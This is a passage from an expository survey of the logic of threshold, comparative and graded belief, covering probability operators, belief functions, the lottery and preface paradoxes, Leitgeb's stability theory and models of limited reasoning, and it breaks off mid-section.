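Even without learning anything new, Eva and Tom differ in that Eva considers world 1 more probable than world 2, and Tom considers it less probable. To express this directly, we can add a two-place operator ≽, where φ≽ψ means that φ is at least as probable as ψ, and define φ≻ψ as the negation of ψ≽φ. Threshold belief in φ at c = 1/2 is then φ≻¬φ, and certainty of φ is φ≽⊤.

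Krister Segerberg gave a complete logic for such an operator in 1971, and Peter Gärdenfors simplified it in 1975 for finite sets of worlds. Both encode the cancellation conditions of Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg in a scheme with an instance for every number m:

- If the agent is certain that exactly as many of φ₁, …, φₘ as of ψ₁, …, ψₘ are true, and each φ except φₘ is at least as probable as the ψ with the same number, then ψₘ is at least as probable as φₘ.

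Conditional belief at c = 1/2 and comparison can each be defined in terms of the other. The agent believes ψ supposing φ exactly when φ∧ψ ≻ φ∧¬ψ. Conversely, φ≻ψ holds exactly when the agent believes φ supposing that exactly one of φ and ψ is true. The second equivalence holds because P(φ) and P(ψ) both include P(φ∧ψ), and subtracting it from each leaves the comparison unchanged.

Van Eijck and Li illustrate the last step with John von Neumann's method for getting a fair result from a biased coin. The method is to toss the coin twice, use the first result if the two differ, and start again otherwise. Since heads has the same probability on both tosses, heads followed by tails is as probable as tails followed by heads. Van Eijck and Li also show that adding the Segerberg–Gärdenfors scheme to their calculus makes the calculus complete for agents with credences. The sure-thing principle then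 becomes provable, because the comparisons behind its two premises add up to the comparison in its conclusion.

Comparing probabilities does not replace thresholds other than 1/2. If there are two worlds, an agent with credences of 0.7 and 0.3 makes the same comparisons as one with 0.6 and 0.4. At a threshold of 2/3, only the first agent believes that world 1 is actual.

### Every rational threshold at once

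Another way to extend the language is to add an operator Lᵣ for every rational number r from 0 to 1, where Lᵣφ means that φ has credence at least r. Threshold belief is then definable for every rational threshold c, because φ has credence above c exactly when ¬φ does not have credence at least 1 − c.

Robert Aumann proposed axioms for these operators in 1995. Heifetz and Mongin, in *The Modal Logic of Probability*, adapt them as follows, with ordinary propositional logic in the background:

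- L₀φ and Lᵣ⊤.
- Lᵣ(φ∧ψ) ∧ Lₛ(φ∧¬ψ) → Lᵣ₊ₛφ, if r + s is at most 1.
- ¬Lᵣ(φ∧ψ) ∧ ¬Lₛ(φ∧¬ψ) → ¬Lᵣ₊ₛφ, if r + s is at most 1.
- Lᵣφ → ¬Lₛ¬φ, if r + s is above 1.
- If φ and ψ are logically equivalent, so are Lᵣφ and Lᵣψ.

Heifetz and Mongin prove that these axioms are not a complete statement of the rules of probability. Suppose that two incompatible claims have credences of at most 0.3 and at most 0.2. Their disjunction then has credence at most 0.5, but the axioms do not prove this in general. The third axiom adds only strict upper bounds. From "at most 0.3" we can infer "below 0.3 + ε" for any positive ε, so the axiom implies that the disjunction has credence below 0.5 + 2ε. But a proof is finite, so it can use only finitely many values of ε, and these never rule out every credence above 0.5.

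Heifetz and Mongin replace the two addition axioms with a single scheme. If the lists φ₁, …, φₘ and ψ₁, …, ψₙ always contain equally many true sentences, then the credences of the φs and the credences of the ψs have the same sum. Given lower bounds for all the φs and upper bounds for all the ψs except ψₙ, we can subtract the sum of the upper bounds from the sum of the lower bounds to get a lower bound for ψₙ.

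The example now follows in one step. Let the only φ be the tautology, and let the ψs be the two incompatible claims and the claim that neither is true. Exactly one of the ψs is true at each world, so the claim that neither is true has credence at least 1 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5, and the disjunction of the other two has credence at most 0.5. Heifetz and Mongin prove that the repaired system is complete and decidable. They left open whether adding the missing principle about upper bounds to Aumann's axioms would have been enough.

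Zhou (2007), in *Complete Deductive Systems for Probability Logic with Application to Harsanyi Type Spaces*, keeps the two addition axioms and adds a limit rule, which says that γ→Lᵣφ is provable if γ→Lₛφ is provable for every s below r. This rule has infinitely many premises, but Zhou confirms Lawrence Moss's conjecture that a finite rule can replace it. For any γ and φ there is a small number ε, which depends only on their form, such that a proof of γ→Lₛφ for s = r − ε is enough to derive γ→Lᵣφ. Zhou finds ε by Fourier–Motzkin elimination, a method for solving linear inequalities by removing one variable at a time.

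Both completeness theorems concern single sentences and do not extend to infinite sets of sentences. Consider the set that contains "φ has credence at least r" for every r below 1/2, together with "φ does not have credence at least 1/2". Each finite subset is satisfiable, but the whole set is not. Adding the limit rule does not fully remove the problem, since Zhou shows that even sets closed under the rule can be finitely satisfiable without being satisfiable. Zhou also shows that completeness for infinite sets fails even when the language has only finitely many values of r.

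Graded operators are especially useful when agents have credences about each other's credences. In one of Zhou's examples, two players each toss a coin and see only their own result. Player 1's coin is fair, and player 2's lands heads twice as often as tails. If both coins land heads, player 1 has credence 1/3 that player 2 saw tails. After seeing tails, player 2 would have credence 1/2 that both coins landed tails, so player 1 has credence 1/3 that player 2 has that credence. Game theorists model such nested credences with type spaces, which John Harsanyi introduced in the 1960s. Zhou gives a complete logic for type spaces.

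No graded sentence means that world 1 is more probable than world 2, although "World 1 has credence at least 0.4" does distinguish Eva from Tom. Any graded sentence mentions only finitely many values of r, so we can choose two different credences so close together that none of these values separates them. Swapping the credences of the two worlds then reverses the comparison but leaves the truth value of the sentence unchanged.

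### Comparing lists of claims

*The Logic of Qualitative Probability* (Delgrande, Renne and Sack, 2019) combines the strengths of the two approaches by comparing lists of sentences instead of single sentences. One list is at most as probable as another if the credences of its sentences add up to no more than those of the other list. A sentence may occur several times in a list. For example, φ has credence above 2/3 exactly when the list φ, φ, φ is more probable than the list ⊤, ⊤. Similarly, when ψ has positive credence, φ has credence above 2/3 given ψ if three copies of φ∧ψ are more probable than two copies of ψ.

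| Language | "φ is more probable than ψ" | "φ has credence above 2/3" | "φ has credence above 2/3 given ψ" |
|---|---|---|---|
| B at c = 1/2, with K | No | No | No |
| Conditional belief at c = 1/2 | Yes | No | No |
| Comparison of two sentences | Yes | No | No |
| Graded operators Lᵣ | No | Yes | No |
| Comparison of lists | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lists also simplify the axioms. Delgrande and colleagues object that the Segerberg–Gärdenfors scheme is infinite and hard to understand, and that its instances grow exponentially with m. With lists, two comparisons can be added and whatever occurs on both sides cancelled, so finitely many axiom schemes are enough. For instance, these schemes rule out the four comparisons that refuted de Finetti's conjecture.

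Comparisons of lists can express any linear inequality with rational coefficients between credences. They cannot express that φ and ψ are independent, because independence requires P(φ∧ψ) to equal the product of P(φ) and P(ψ).

### Agents without a single probability measure

All of these languages describe an agent with one definite credence in each proposition. Ellsberg's urn suggests that people do not always have one. Someone who knows only that half the balls are yellow or blue may have no particular credence that a ball drawn from the urn will be yellow.

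Belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed, represent such an agent by letting it assign credence to a set of worlds without dividing that credence among the members. The value b(X) is the total credence assigned to X and its subsets. For the urn, the agent can assign 1/4 to red, 1/4 to green and 1/2 to the set {yellow, blue}. Then b is 0 for both yellow and blue, but 1/2 for "yellow or blue". In general, b(X∪Y) is at least b(X) + b(Y) − b(X∩Y), whereas a probability measure requires equality.

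*Modal Semantics for Reasoning with Probability and Uncertainty* (Guallart 2024) compares two kinds of model for these agents. In a probabilistic Kripke model, each world has its own set of weights on worlds. The weights add up to 1, and the credence in X is the sum of the weights of the worlds in X. A belief neighbourhood model instead has, for each number r, a neighbourhood function that lists the propositions whose value is at least r.

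In Guallart's example, b({2}) = 0.4, b({3}) = 0.3 and b({2,3}) = 1. The neighbourhood model represents these values directly, but no probabilistic Kripke model can, because a weight of 0.4 on world 2 would leave 0.6 for world 3 rather than 0.3. Infinitely many probabilistic models are compatible with the values as lower bounds, with a weight anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7 on world 2, but each adds a precise credence that the agent does not have.

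Belief functions have two familiar special cases. If all the credence goes to single worlds, b is a probability measure. If it all goes to one set R(w), then b(X) is 1 when X includes R(w) and 0 otherwise, which is the Kripke condition for □.

They also produce neighbourhood models that no probability measure agrees with. In the seven-world model, the neighbourhoods are the sets that include at least one of seven triples. An agent has exactly these beliefs if it assigns 1/7 to each triple and believes every set with a value above 0.1, because a set that includes a triple has a value of at least 1/7 and any other set has value 0.

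A similar construction works for every finite model of KB. We divide almost all the credence equally among the smallest neighbourhoods, assign the rest to the set of all worlds, and choose a low enough threshold. KB therefore proves exactly the principles that hold for belief functions with an unspecified threshold, even though it is incomplete for probability measures at every threshold. The threshold has to be low because every belief function lies at or below some probability measure, so the argument from counting worlds still shows that an agent with the seven-world beliefs must have a threshold below 3/7.

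Guallart's contrast between Kripke and neighbourhood models depends on the Kripke models having no structure beyond their weights. In *A Modal Logic for Uncertainty*, Corsi, Flaminio and colleagues (2023) add an accessibility relation independent of the weights and obtain belief functions as the probability of □φ. A model with four worlds gives Guallart's numbers. A p-world has weight 0.4 and a ¬p-world has weight 0.3, and each is accessible only from itself. The remaining 0.3 is on two mutually accessible worlds, and p is true at only one of them. Then □p has probability 0.4 and □¬p has probability 0.3.

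Reversing the order of the operators gives lower probabilities, which are more general than belief functions. The lower probability of φ is its smallest probability under any measure in a given set, and Corsi and colleagues obtain it as the smallest value of P(φ) at any accessible world. Suppose an agent knows that two coins are each fair, but not whether a mechanism makes them always match or always differ. The lower probability that a given coin lands heads is 1/2. "Both land heads" has lower probability 0, because the coins may always differ, and "at least one lands heads" has lower probability 1/2, because they may always match. No belief function has these values, since it would have to give "at least one lands heads" a value of at least 1/2 + 1/2 − 0 = 1.

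*Propositional Quantification and Comparison in Modal Logic* (Ding 2021) studies comparisons of likelihood for agents with a set of probability measures. φ is at least as likely as ψ if every measure in the set gives φ at least as high a probability as ψ, so two claims may be incomparable. "More likely" then has two senses. In the weak sense, φ is at least as likely as ψ but not conversely, and in the strong sense, every measure gives φ a higher probability. If a coin is either fair or biased towards heads, heads is more likely than tails only in the weak sense. Ding proves that "at least as likely as" cannot define the strong sense, so a language that expresses both needs a separate operator for it.

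Learning can make such an agent less opinionated, a phenomenon called dilation. Before seeing either of the two linked coins, the agent considers heads and tails equally likely for the first. After it learns that the second landed heads, one of its measures assigns probability 1 to heads on the first coin and another assigns probability 0, so it can no longer compare heads with tails. Ding shows that comparative operators can express dilation without any numbers in the language.

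### Knowing a value

Agents also have beliefs about the values of quantities, such as a patient's diagnosis or income bracket. *A Dual-Threshold Probabilistic Knowing Value Logic* (Wang, 2026) adds an operator for these beliefs to the graded operators. At threshold r, it holds of a term t if there is exactly one value to which the agent gives credence at least r. Suppose an attacker trying to infer a patient's disease from anonymised data has credences of 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15 in three diseases. At a threshold of 0.6, the operator holds of the patient's disease because only the first credence is high enough, although the attacker may still be wrong about the disease.

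Credences in equations between terms do not express that some particular value is probable enough, because Wang's language has no names for the values. For example, an attacker can be certain that two patients have the same disease while having no idea which disease it is.

Graded operators allow any threshold from 0 to 1, but Wang requires the threshold for values to be above 1/2. Suppose the attacker's credences in three diseases are 0.42, 0.37 and 0.21. Only one disease would reach a threshold of 0.4, but two would reach 0.35, so if the threshold were lowered from 0.4 to 0.35, the attacker would no longer know the disease. This cannot happen with thresholds above 1/2, because at most one value can have credence above 1/2.

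Like threshold beliefs, these attitudes need not combine. An attacker may have settled on a disease and on an income bracket, but not on the pair. To obtain completeness, Wang has to supplement the axioms with consistency conditions ensuring that a single model can satisfy both the agents' credences and their attitudes to values.

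## Should a rational agent believe the conjunction of its beliefs?

A threshold believer can believe each of many claims without believing that all of them are true. The debate over whether such an agent is rational centres on two paradoxes, both of which derive a contradiction from the Lockean thesis and closure under conjunction.

### The lottery and the preface

Henry Kyburg introduced the lottery paradox in 1961. Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Silva (2024), in *The Lockean Thesis*, derives a contradiction from assumptions that amount to these:

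1. It is rational to have credence 0.999 that any given ticket will lose.
2. It is rational to believe whatever it is rational to have high enough credence in, and 0.999 is high enough.
3. If it is rational to believe each of several claims, it is rational to believe their conjunction.
4. It is rational to believe that some ticket will win.
5. It is never rational to believe a claim and also believe its negation.

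By 1 and 2, it is rational to believe of each ticket that it will lose. By 3, it is then rational to believe that they will all lose, which is the negation of the belief in 4. This contradicts 5.

David Makinson published the preface paradox in 1965. An author has good grounds for every claim in a book, but knows from experience that long books contain mistakes and says so in the preface. Suppose there are 1,000 independent claims, each with credence 0.99. The credence that they are all true is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. The premises are:

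1. It is rational for the author to have credence 0.99996 that at least one claim is false.
2. It is rational to believe a claim if and only if it is rational to have high enough credence in it, and 0.99996 is high enough.
3. If it is rational to believe each of several claims, it is rational to believe their conjunction.
4. It is rational for the author to believe each claim in the book.
5. It is never rational to believe a claim and also believe its negation.

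It is rational to believe that the whole book is true, by 3 and 4, but it is also rational to believe that it is not, by 1 and 2.

Silva suggests giving up the "only if" half of the Lockean thesis as one way out, so that an author may rationally believe something improbable. But the derivation above uses only the "if" half, so someone who accepts all the other premises has to give up both halves.

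Some philosophers hold that merely statistical evidence, however strong, never justifies belief. This view blocks the lottery paradox, where the only evidence about a ticket is the number of tickets, but not the preface paradox, where the author's evidence for each claim is ordinary research or memory.

| Response | Premise rejected in the lottery | Premise rejected in the preface |
|---|---|---|
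| Kyburg and Foley: rational belief need not satisfy closure | 3 | 3 |
| Belief requires certainty | 2 | 2 and 4 |
| Merely statistical evidence never justifies belief | 2 | None, so the paradox remains |
| Leitgeb: the strongest belief must be stable | 2 | 2 and 4 |
| Lin and Kelly: belief depends on ratios of credences | 2 | 2 |

### Giving up closure

The main argument against closure is that risk accumulates. Silva gives the example of twelve independent claims, each with credence 0.9. Their conjunction has credence 0.28, so closure would require the agent to believe something it can work out is probably false.

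Defenders of closure reply that agents need to combine their beliefs in order to plan. According to Genin, in *Full & Partial Belief*, most philosophers agree that someone who believes P will accept P as a premise in reasoning, planning and deliberation. For example, a New Yorker who believes that the A train is running express will take it to Harlem. But a plan usually rests on several beliefs, and it succeeds only if they are all true. If the traveller may not believe the conjunction, it is unclear what entitles them to use the beliefs together.

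According to *Argument-based Belief in Topological Structures* (2017), Foley answers this question by distinguishing an agent's beliefs from its deductive reasoning. Deduction is closed under conjunction, because anyone who assumes p and assumes q may infer p∧q, but belief is not. An agent can therefore deduce a conclusion from twelve of its beliefs and still decline to believe it if its credence in the conclusion is too low.

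This works well for arguments but less well for plans. A traveller whose plan depends on twelve independent beliefs all being true, each with credence 0.9, will probably fail. The traveller can't see this from the list of beliefs alone, and has to check the credences to know which beliefs are safe to rely on together.

Another objection is that inconsistent beliefs are defective because at least one of them must be false. In the lottery, an agent who believes of each ticket that it will lose is right about 999 tickets and wrong about one. Since nothing distinguishes the tickets, the only way to avoid the mistake while treating them alike is to suspend judgement about all of them. Without closure under conjunction, the agent also never believes a contradiction, and the inconsistency does not commit it to believing everything. Makinson wrote of the author in the preface paradox that "the man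 is being rational though inconsistent".

Even if inconsistency is acceptable, deriving a contradiction from someone's position can count against it, and how much depends on the number of premises. By the bound 1 − n(1−c) on the credence of a conjunction, n inconsistent beliefs cannot all have credence above (n−1)/n. Deriving a contradiction from three claims therefore shows that at least one of them has a credence of 2/3 or less, which is a serious criticism, whereas deriving one from a thousand claims shows only that at least one has a credence of 0.999 or less.

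Inconsistent beliefs can be evidence about an agent's threshold for belief. Hawthorne and Bovens (1999), in *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*, follow Foley and use versions of the preface and lottery paradoxes to work out how belief relates to degrees of confidence. For example, if someone believes of each ticket that it will lose when there are eleven tickets, but not when there are ten, their threshold is at least 9/10 and below 10/11.

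An agent can also keep both closure and the Lockean thesis by requiring a higher probability for each belief. Bonzio, Cevolani and Flaminio (2021), in *How to Believe Long Conjunctions of Beliefs*, calculate how probable the individual claims must be for their conjunction to reach the threshold. They call this view "quasi-dogmatism" because the agent believes only what is nearly certain. If the threshold is 0.9 and the book has 1,000 claims, a credence of 0.9999 in each is enough, since the uncertainties then add up to at most 0.1. A longer book requires higher credences, so an author who adds a chapter at the end may have to stop believing a claim in chapter one. In a second version of the view, the claims fall short of certainty by infinitesimal amounts. Any finite number of infinitesimals adds up to another infinitesimal, so the length of the book no longer matters.

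### Leitgeb's stability theory

Hannes Leitgeb proposed in 2013 that an agent's strongest belief should be stable, meaning that the agent's credence in it stays above a threshold t when the agent learns anything compatible with that belief. Assume there are finitely many worlds, each with positive credence, and let X be a non-empty set of them.

Short of ruling out X entirely, evidence lowers the probability of X most when it leaves open only the least probable world in X and every world outside X. X then keeps a probability above 1/2 if that one world is more probable than all the worlds outside X combined. So X is stable at t = 1/2 exactly when each of its worlds is more probable than everything outside X. For a higher t, Mierzewski's condition is that each world in X must be more than t/(1−t) times as probable as everything outside X.

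Stable sets are nested. If neither of two stable sets included the other, each would contain a world the other lacked. Each of these worlds would have to be more probable than the other, which is impossible. So there is always a smallest stable set, and under Leitgeb's stability rule the agent believes that set and everything it entails. The smallest stable set serves as R(w), the set of accessible worlds, so this kind of belief has a normal logic.

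Suppose the credences in worlds 1 to 4 are 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. Then {1} is stable at 1/2 because 0.6 is more than the 0.4 outside the set. {1,2} is stable because 0.25 is more than the 0.15 outside, and {1,2,3} is stable because 0.1 is more than the 0.05 outside. The set of all four worlds is stable because there is nothing outside it. The smallest stable set is {1}, so the agent believes that world 1 is actual.

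In a fair lottery, every ticket is equally likely to win, so a set that leaves out even one ticket is not stable, and the agent believes only what is certain. Even with a million tickets, it does not believe that ticket 1 will lose, although it believed that world 1 was actual with a credence of 0.6.

The preface gives an even stranger result. Suppose the worlds differ only in which of the author's claims are true, and the claims are independent with credence 0.99 each. If the book has 68 claims, they are all true with probability 0.505, and the author believes the whole book. With 69 claims, this probability falls just below 1/2, and the smallest stable set contains every world in which at least two claims are true. The author then believes only that at least two of the claims are true, so adding one claim has removed nearly every belief about the subject of the book. With 1,000 claims,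 the author believes only that at least one of them is true.

These results depend on how finely the worlds divide the possibilities. Suppose the agent with four worlds also considers an unrelated fair coin toss. Each world splits in two, and the credences become 0.3, 0.3, 0.125, 0.125, 0.05, 0.05, 0.025 and 0.025. The two likeliest worlds do not form a stable set, because each has probability 0.3 and the worlds outside the set total 0.4. Adding the next two worlds fails because each has probability 0.125 and the rest total 0.15. Adding two more fails because each has probability 0.05 and the rest also total 0.05. Only the set of all eight worlds is stable. Considering the coin has therefore made the agent lose every belief that was not certain, although its credences about the original four worlds have not changed.

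Leitgeb accepts this dependence and treats the division of possibilities as part of the context in which an agent holds a belief. That is plausible for an agent who considers one question at a time. But planning often requires combining the answers to several questions, and the combined question divides the possibilities more finely. The agent may lose its original beliefs under this finer division, even though the stability rule guarantees that it can combine beliefs held under a single division.

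### Which thresholds give closed beliefs?

An agent whose strongest belief is stable may also satisfy the Lockean thesis. The next table shows what the agent with credences of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05 believes at each threshold c, if belief means credence above c. Each range of c includes its lower end but not its upper end.

| Threshold c | Strongest belief | Does C hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | {1} | Yes |
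| 0.6 to 0.75 | None | No |
| 0.75 to 0.85 | {1,2} | Yes |
| 0.85 to 0.9 | None | No |
| 0.9 to 0.95 | {1,2,3} | Yes |
| 0.95 to 1 | {1,2,3,4} | Yes |

The strongest beliefs in the table are exactly the sets that are stable at 1/2. Suppose that a threshold believer satisfies C, and let X be its strongest belief. If some world w in X were no more probable than all the worlds outside X combined, the claim that w is not actual would be at least as probable as X, so the agent would believe it. But X does not entail this claim, so X would not be the strongest belief. Conversely, if X is stable at 1/2, any set that lacks some world in X is less probable than X, so an agent with a threshold just below P(X) believes exactly the consequences of X.

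Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, prove this result for agents who believe whatever has credence of at least a threshold λ. They also give a simple test for whether any threshold below 1 produces closed beliefs that go beyond certainties. There must be a "step", meaning a world that is more probable than all the less probable worlds together, where at least one world is less probable. The four-world agent has steps at worlds 1, 2 and 3, one for each of its stable sets other than the full set. A fair lottery has no steps. (The paper describes stability as a stronger requirement than closure, but that comparison concerns stability at λ. At 1/2 the two coincide.)

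If an agent's beliefs are closed under conjunction, its strongest belief needs a higher credence the more worlds it leaves open. Flaminio and colleagues conclude that a strongest belief containing n worlds must have credence above n/(n+1), because each of those worlds is more probable than all the worlds outside the belief combined. With 99 worlds, the credence must be above 0.99.

The same condition explains why C is valid for one belief operator that requires high probability, even though C fails for threshold belief. *Epistemic Logic of Likelihood and Belief* (2022) adds this operator to the logic that compares lists of claims, and reads Bφ as belief in φ with probability at least r, where r is above 1/2. C can hold because high probability is necessary for this kind of belief but not sufficient. The agent's strongest belief is the smallest set that has probability at least r and is stable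 at 1/2.

At r = 0.87, for example, the four-world agent's strongest belief is {1,2,3}. The agent does not believe {1,2,4}, although that set has credence 0.9. In effect, the logic raises the threshold to the probability of the next stable set, which here is 0.95. The paper derives stability from C and the principle that an agent who believes φ, and believes that ψ is at least as likely as φ, also believes ψ. Together, these require the strongest belief to be stable for the same reason as above.

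The logic also inherits the dependence of belief on how the possibilities are divided. In one of its examples, a patient gives credence 0.6 to the possibility that she does not have a certain disease and will get better, and at r = 0.55 she believes this. If she divides that possibility into three, according to what else might explain her condition, the parts have credences of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.05. She then no longer believes it, although its total credence is still 0.6.

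### Closing beliefs by changing credences

An agent whose beliefs are not closed could instead adjust its credences. Flaminio and colleagues propose a revision that makes the agent believe ψ with as little change as possible. If ψ already has credence λ or more, nothing changes. Otherwise, the revision raises the credence of ψ to exactly λ and preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the worlds where ψ is true, and likewise for the worlds where it is false. Of all the probability measures that give ψ credence λ, this one is closest to the original in relative entropy, a standard measure of the difference between distributions.

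Suppose the four-world agent believes whatever has credence of at least 0.9. It believes {1,2,3} and {1,2,4}, but not {1,2}, which has credence 0.85. Revising by {1,2} changes the four credences to about 0.635, 0.265, 0.067 and 0.033. Now {1,2} has credence 0.9 and is the strongest belief, so C holds. The credences change by a total of 0.1, compared with 0.3 if the agent had conditioned on {1,2}.

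Revising by a proposition ψ that the agent does not yet believe closes its beliefs under conjunction exactly when every world where ψ is true ends up with credence above 1−λ. This is possible even in a lottery. With ten tickets and λ = 0.9, the agent can raise its credence that one of tickets 1 to 8 will win from 0.8 to 0.9. Each of those tickets then has credence 0.1125, which is above 1−λ = 0.1, the credence left for tickets 9 and 10 together. A small change in credence can therefore be enough to restore closure, but the example gives no reason to make it, since the agent has no evidence against tickets 9 and 10.

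The revision need not preserve closure when the agent later learns something else. In *Minimal and Credibility-Limited Iterated Revision of Deductively Closed Lockean Belief Sets*, Flaminio and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore news that would lead to beliefs that are not closed. This keeps the beliefs closed and consistent, but it makes the agent's response to news erratic. At λ = 0.85, the four-world agent would accept that world 4 is actual, which has credence 0.05. It would ignore the weaker claim that world 2 or world 4 is actual, although this has credence 0.3, because accepting it would raise world 4 only to about 0.142, below the 0.15 left for the other worlds. (The paper states that an agent who would accept a claim would also accept anything the claim entails. This example is a counterexample.)

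### Closed beliefs and new evidence

Under both the threshold rule and the stability rule, when an agent conditions on new evidence, its old beliefs alone do not determine its new ones. Eva had credences of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 in three worlds. Her smallest stable set at 1/2 is {1,2}, because 0.35 is more than 0.25, so she believes that world 3 is not actual. If she learns this for certain, her credence in world 1 rises to 0.53 and {1} becomes stable. She then believes that world 1 is actual, which she did not believe before, even though she has only learned something she already believed.

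This conflicts with the standard theory of belief revision, published by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson (AGM) in 1985. According to AGM, an agent who learns something compatible with its beliefs should keep them all, add the new information, and believe only what follows from the two together. Mierzewski shows that the stability rule satisfies the requirement to keep old beliefs but not the restriction on new ones.

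Reasoning by cases also fails. In Mierzewski's example, an agent draws a ball from an urn with four red, three green and three blue balls. No set short of all three colours is stable, so the agent does not believe that the ball is not blue. Yet it would believe this if it learned that the ball was green, and also if it learned that the ball was not green, because red would then have credence 4/7. A threshold believer with c = 1/2 already believes that the ball is not blue, because its credence in this is 0.7.

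Leitgeb's later version of the theory, the Humean thesis, is compatible with AGM. It requires the strongest belief to be stable, but that belief need not be the smallest stable set. Eva can therefore keep {1,2} as her strongest belief after learning it. But her threshold then has to change, because the credence of {1,2} rises from 0.75 to 1. Mierzewski objects that it is hard to see why this change would be rational unless one already accepts AGM on other grounds.

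Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly rejected both AGM and the stability rule in 2012. Under their rule, an agent rules out a world if the most probable world is more than q times as probable as that world, for some fixed number q. The agent believes whatever is true at all remaining worlds, so C holds. Conditioning does not change the ratios between the probabilities of worlds consistent with the new evidence, so to revise its beliefs the agent only has to remember which worlds are more than q times as probable as which others. Lin and Kelly prove that the resulting logic includes reasoning by cases.

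But their agent can lose a belief after learning something compatible with it. Suppose the credences in worlds 1, 2 and 3 are in the ratio 4:2:1, and q is 3. The agent rules out world 3, because world 1 is four times as probable. If it then learns that world 1 is not actual, it no longer rules out world 3, because world 2 is only twice as probable. Lin and Kelly prove that, under plausible assumptions about how belief depends on credence, no rule can both allow reasoning by cases and preserve beliefs in such situations.

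The preface paradox poses a greater difficulty for Lin and Kelly's rule, which secures closure by allowing the agent to believe something almost certainly false. The most probable world is the one where all the author's claims are true, and it is 99 times as probable as any world with exactly one mistake. If q is 50, the author rules out every world with a mistake and so believes that the whole book is true. If the book makes 1,000 claims, the author's credence that they are all true is 0.00004.

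| | Threshold belief | Stability rule | Lin and Kelly's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfies C | No | Yes | Yes |
| Every belief is probable | Yes | Yes | No |
| Every sufficiently probable claim is a belief | Yes | No | No |
| Allows reasoning by cases | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keeps its beliefs after news that it did not believe to be false | No | Yes | No |
| Unaffected by how worlds divide the possibilities | Yes | No | No |

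Mierzewski's 2025 representation theorem identifies the revision plans that the stability rule can produce. A revision plan specifies the agent's strongest belief after learning each possible piece of news. At a threshold of 1/2, a plan reduces to comparisons between single worlds and sets of other worlds. A world w outweighs a set X if the agent would believe w after learning that the actual world is either w or in X. After learning A, the agent's strongest belief is the smallest non-empty subset of A whose worlds each outweigh the rest of A. The weighted version of Scott's condition, whose weights are equal at this threshold, then guarantees that some probability measure agrees with these comparisons.

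The theorem makes it possible to describe stable belief and its revision without mentioning probabilities, but it does not simplify the agent's task. With n worlds there are n(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) comparisons, or 5,110 for ten worlds, and ten credences determine them all. If beliefs are meant to spare an agent from tracking its credences, the stability rule does not achieve this.

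## Do these logics describe reasoners with limited time and memory?

Threshold belief violates C because evidence is uncertain, not because reasoning takes effort. A child can check that 7 is prime. Édouard Lucas proved in 1876 that 2¹²⁷ − 1, a number with 39 digits, is also prime. Both theorems are true at every world, so a threshold believer gives each credence 1, but a student with a pencil and an hour may well believe only the first.

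Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, treat logical omniscience as a family of closure conditions, and a model can drop some and keep others. The family includes E, M, C, N and the distribution axiom. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) takes a similarly broad view and examines how omniscience affects accounts of ignorance. If ignorance about φ means believing neither φ nor ¬φ, then N rules out ignorance about any theorem, however hard it is to prove.

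Threshold belief drops only C and the distribution axiom. A logic with E alone also drops M and N, so its agent need not believe Lucas's theorem. But Lucas's theorem and the theorem that 7 is prime express the same proposition, and E always holds in a neighbourhood model, so an agent who doesn't believe Lucas's theorem doesn't believe that 7 is prime either.

With E alone, an agent that believes it will rain also believes "it will rain and 2¹²⁷ − 1 is prime", because the two sentences are true at exactly the same worlds. It believes this conjunction even if it doesn't believe that 2¹²⁷ − 1 is prime. Without M, the agent can fail to infer the second half of a conjunction it believes, an inference real reasoners can make easily. But E still requires it to believe both sentences or neither, although real reasoners would need a proof to see that they are equivalent.

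### Several frames of mind

C can also fail because a mind is divided. Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, proposed a logic of local reasoning, in which an agent is a "society of minds" with separate clusters of beliefs. Each world w has a non-empty collection of sets of worlds, called frames of mind, and the truth condition is:

□φ is true at w if and only if some frame of mind at w has φ true at all its members.

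A politician may believe in one frame of mind that the budget must balance and in another that spending must rise sharply. Fagin and colleagues also mention physicists who use both quantum theory and general relativity while suspecting the two are incompatible.

N holds because there is at least one frame of mind, and theorems are true throughout it. M holds because if φ is true throughout a frame, so is everything φ entails. C fails if, for example, the frames are {1,2} and {1,3}. The agent then believes both propositions but not their conjunction, {1}, because neither frame lies inside {1}. The distribution axiom can fail when the agent believes p in one frame and p→q in another, but no single frame makes both true throughout.

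This model uses no probabilities. Its logic is exactly E with M and N, because any neighbourhood frame that satisfies M and N becomes a local-reasoning model if we treat its neighbourhoods as frames of mind. The seven-world model, which no credences could produce, needs only seven frames of mind, one for each triple. D can also fail, since two frames of mind may contradict each other, but the agent believes a contradiction only if one of its frames of mind contains no worlds.

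In one variant, the agent is "narrow-minded", meaning that in each frame of mind it takes that frame to be the only one it has. It believes that its beliefs are consistent even when they are not. It also believes that it reasons perfectly, which is true within each frame.

Local reasoning therefore limits communication between frames but not inference inside them, so every frame still includes Lucas's theorem. Storing threshold beliefs as frames can also take a lot of memory. If 21 worlds are equally likely and c = 1/2, the smallest believed propositions are the 352,716 sets of eleven worlds. Each needs its own frame, because a smaller frame would make the agent believe a proposition that falls below the threshold. Storing the agent's credence in each world would take only 21 numbers.

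### Conflicting evidence

Johan van Benthem and Eric Pacuit's evidence models start from what an agent has observed or been told. *Argument-based Belief in Topological Structures* builds on them and gives the example of Tom, who asks his colleagues about a new animal at the zoo. Some tell him it is a penguin, some a pterosaur and some a bat. Two colleagues he especially trusts say it can fly and is not a mammal.

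Let the animal be a penguin in world 1, a pterosaur in world 2 and a bat in world 3. Each piece of evidence is a set of worlds: {1}, {2}, {3}, {2,3} for "it can fly" and {1,2} for "it is not a mammal". In van Benthem and Pacuit's account, the agent combines the evidence into bodies that are consistent and as large as possible, and believes whatever all of these bodies support. Tom has three such bodies, one for each animal, so he believes only that the animal is one of the three.

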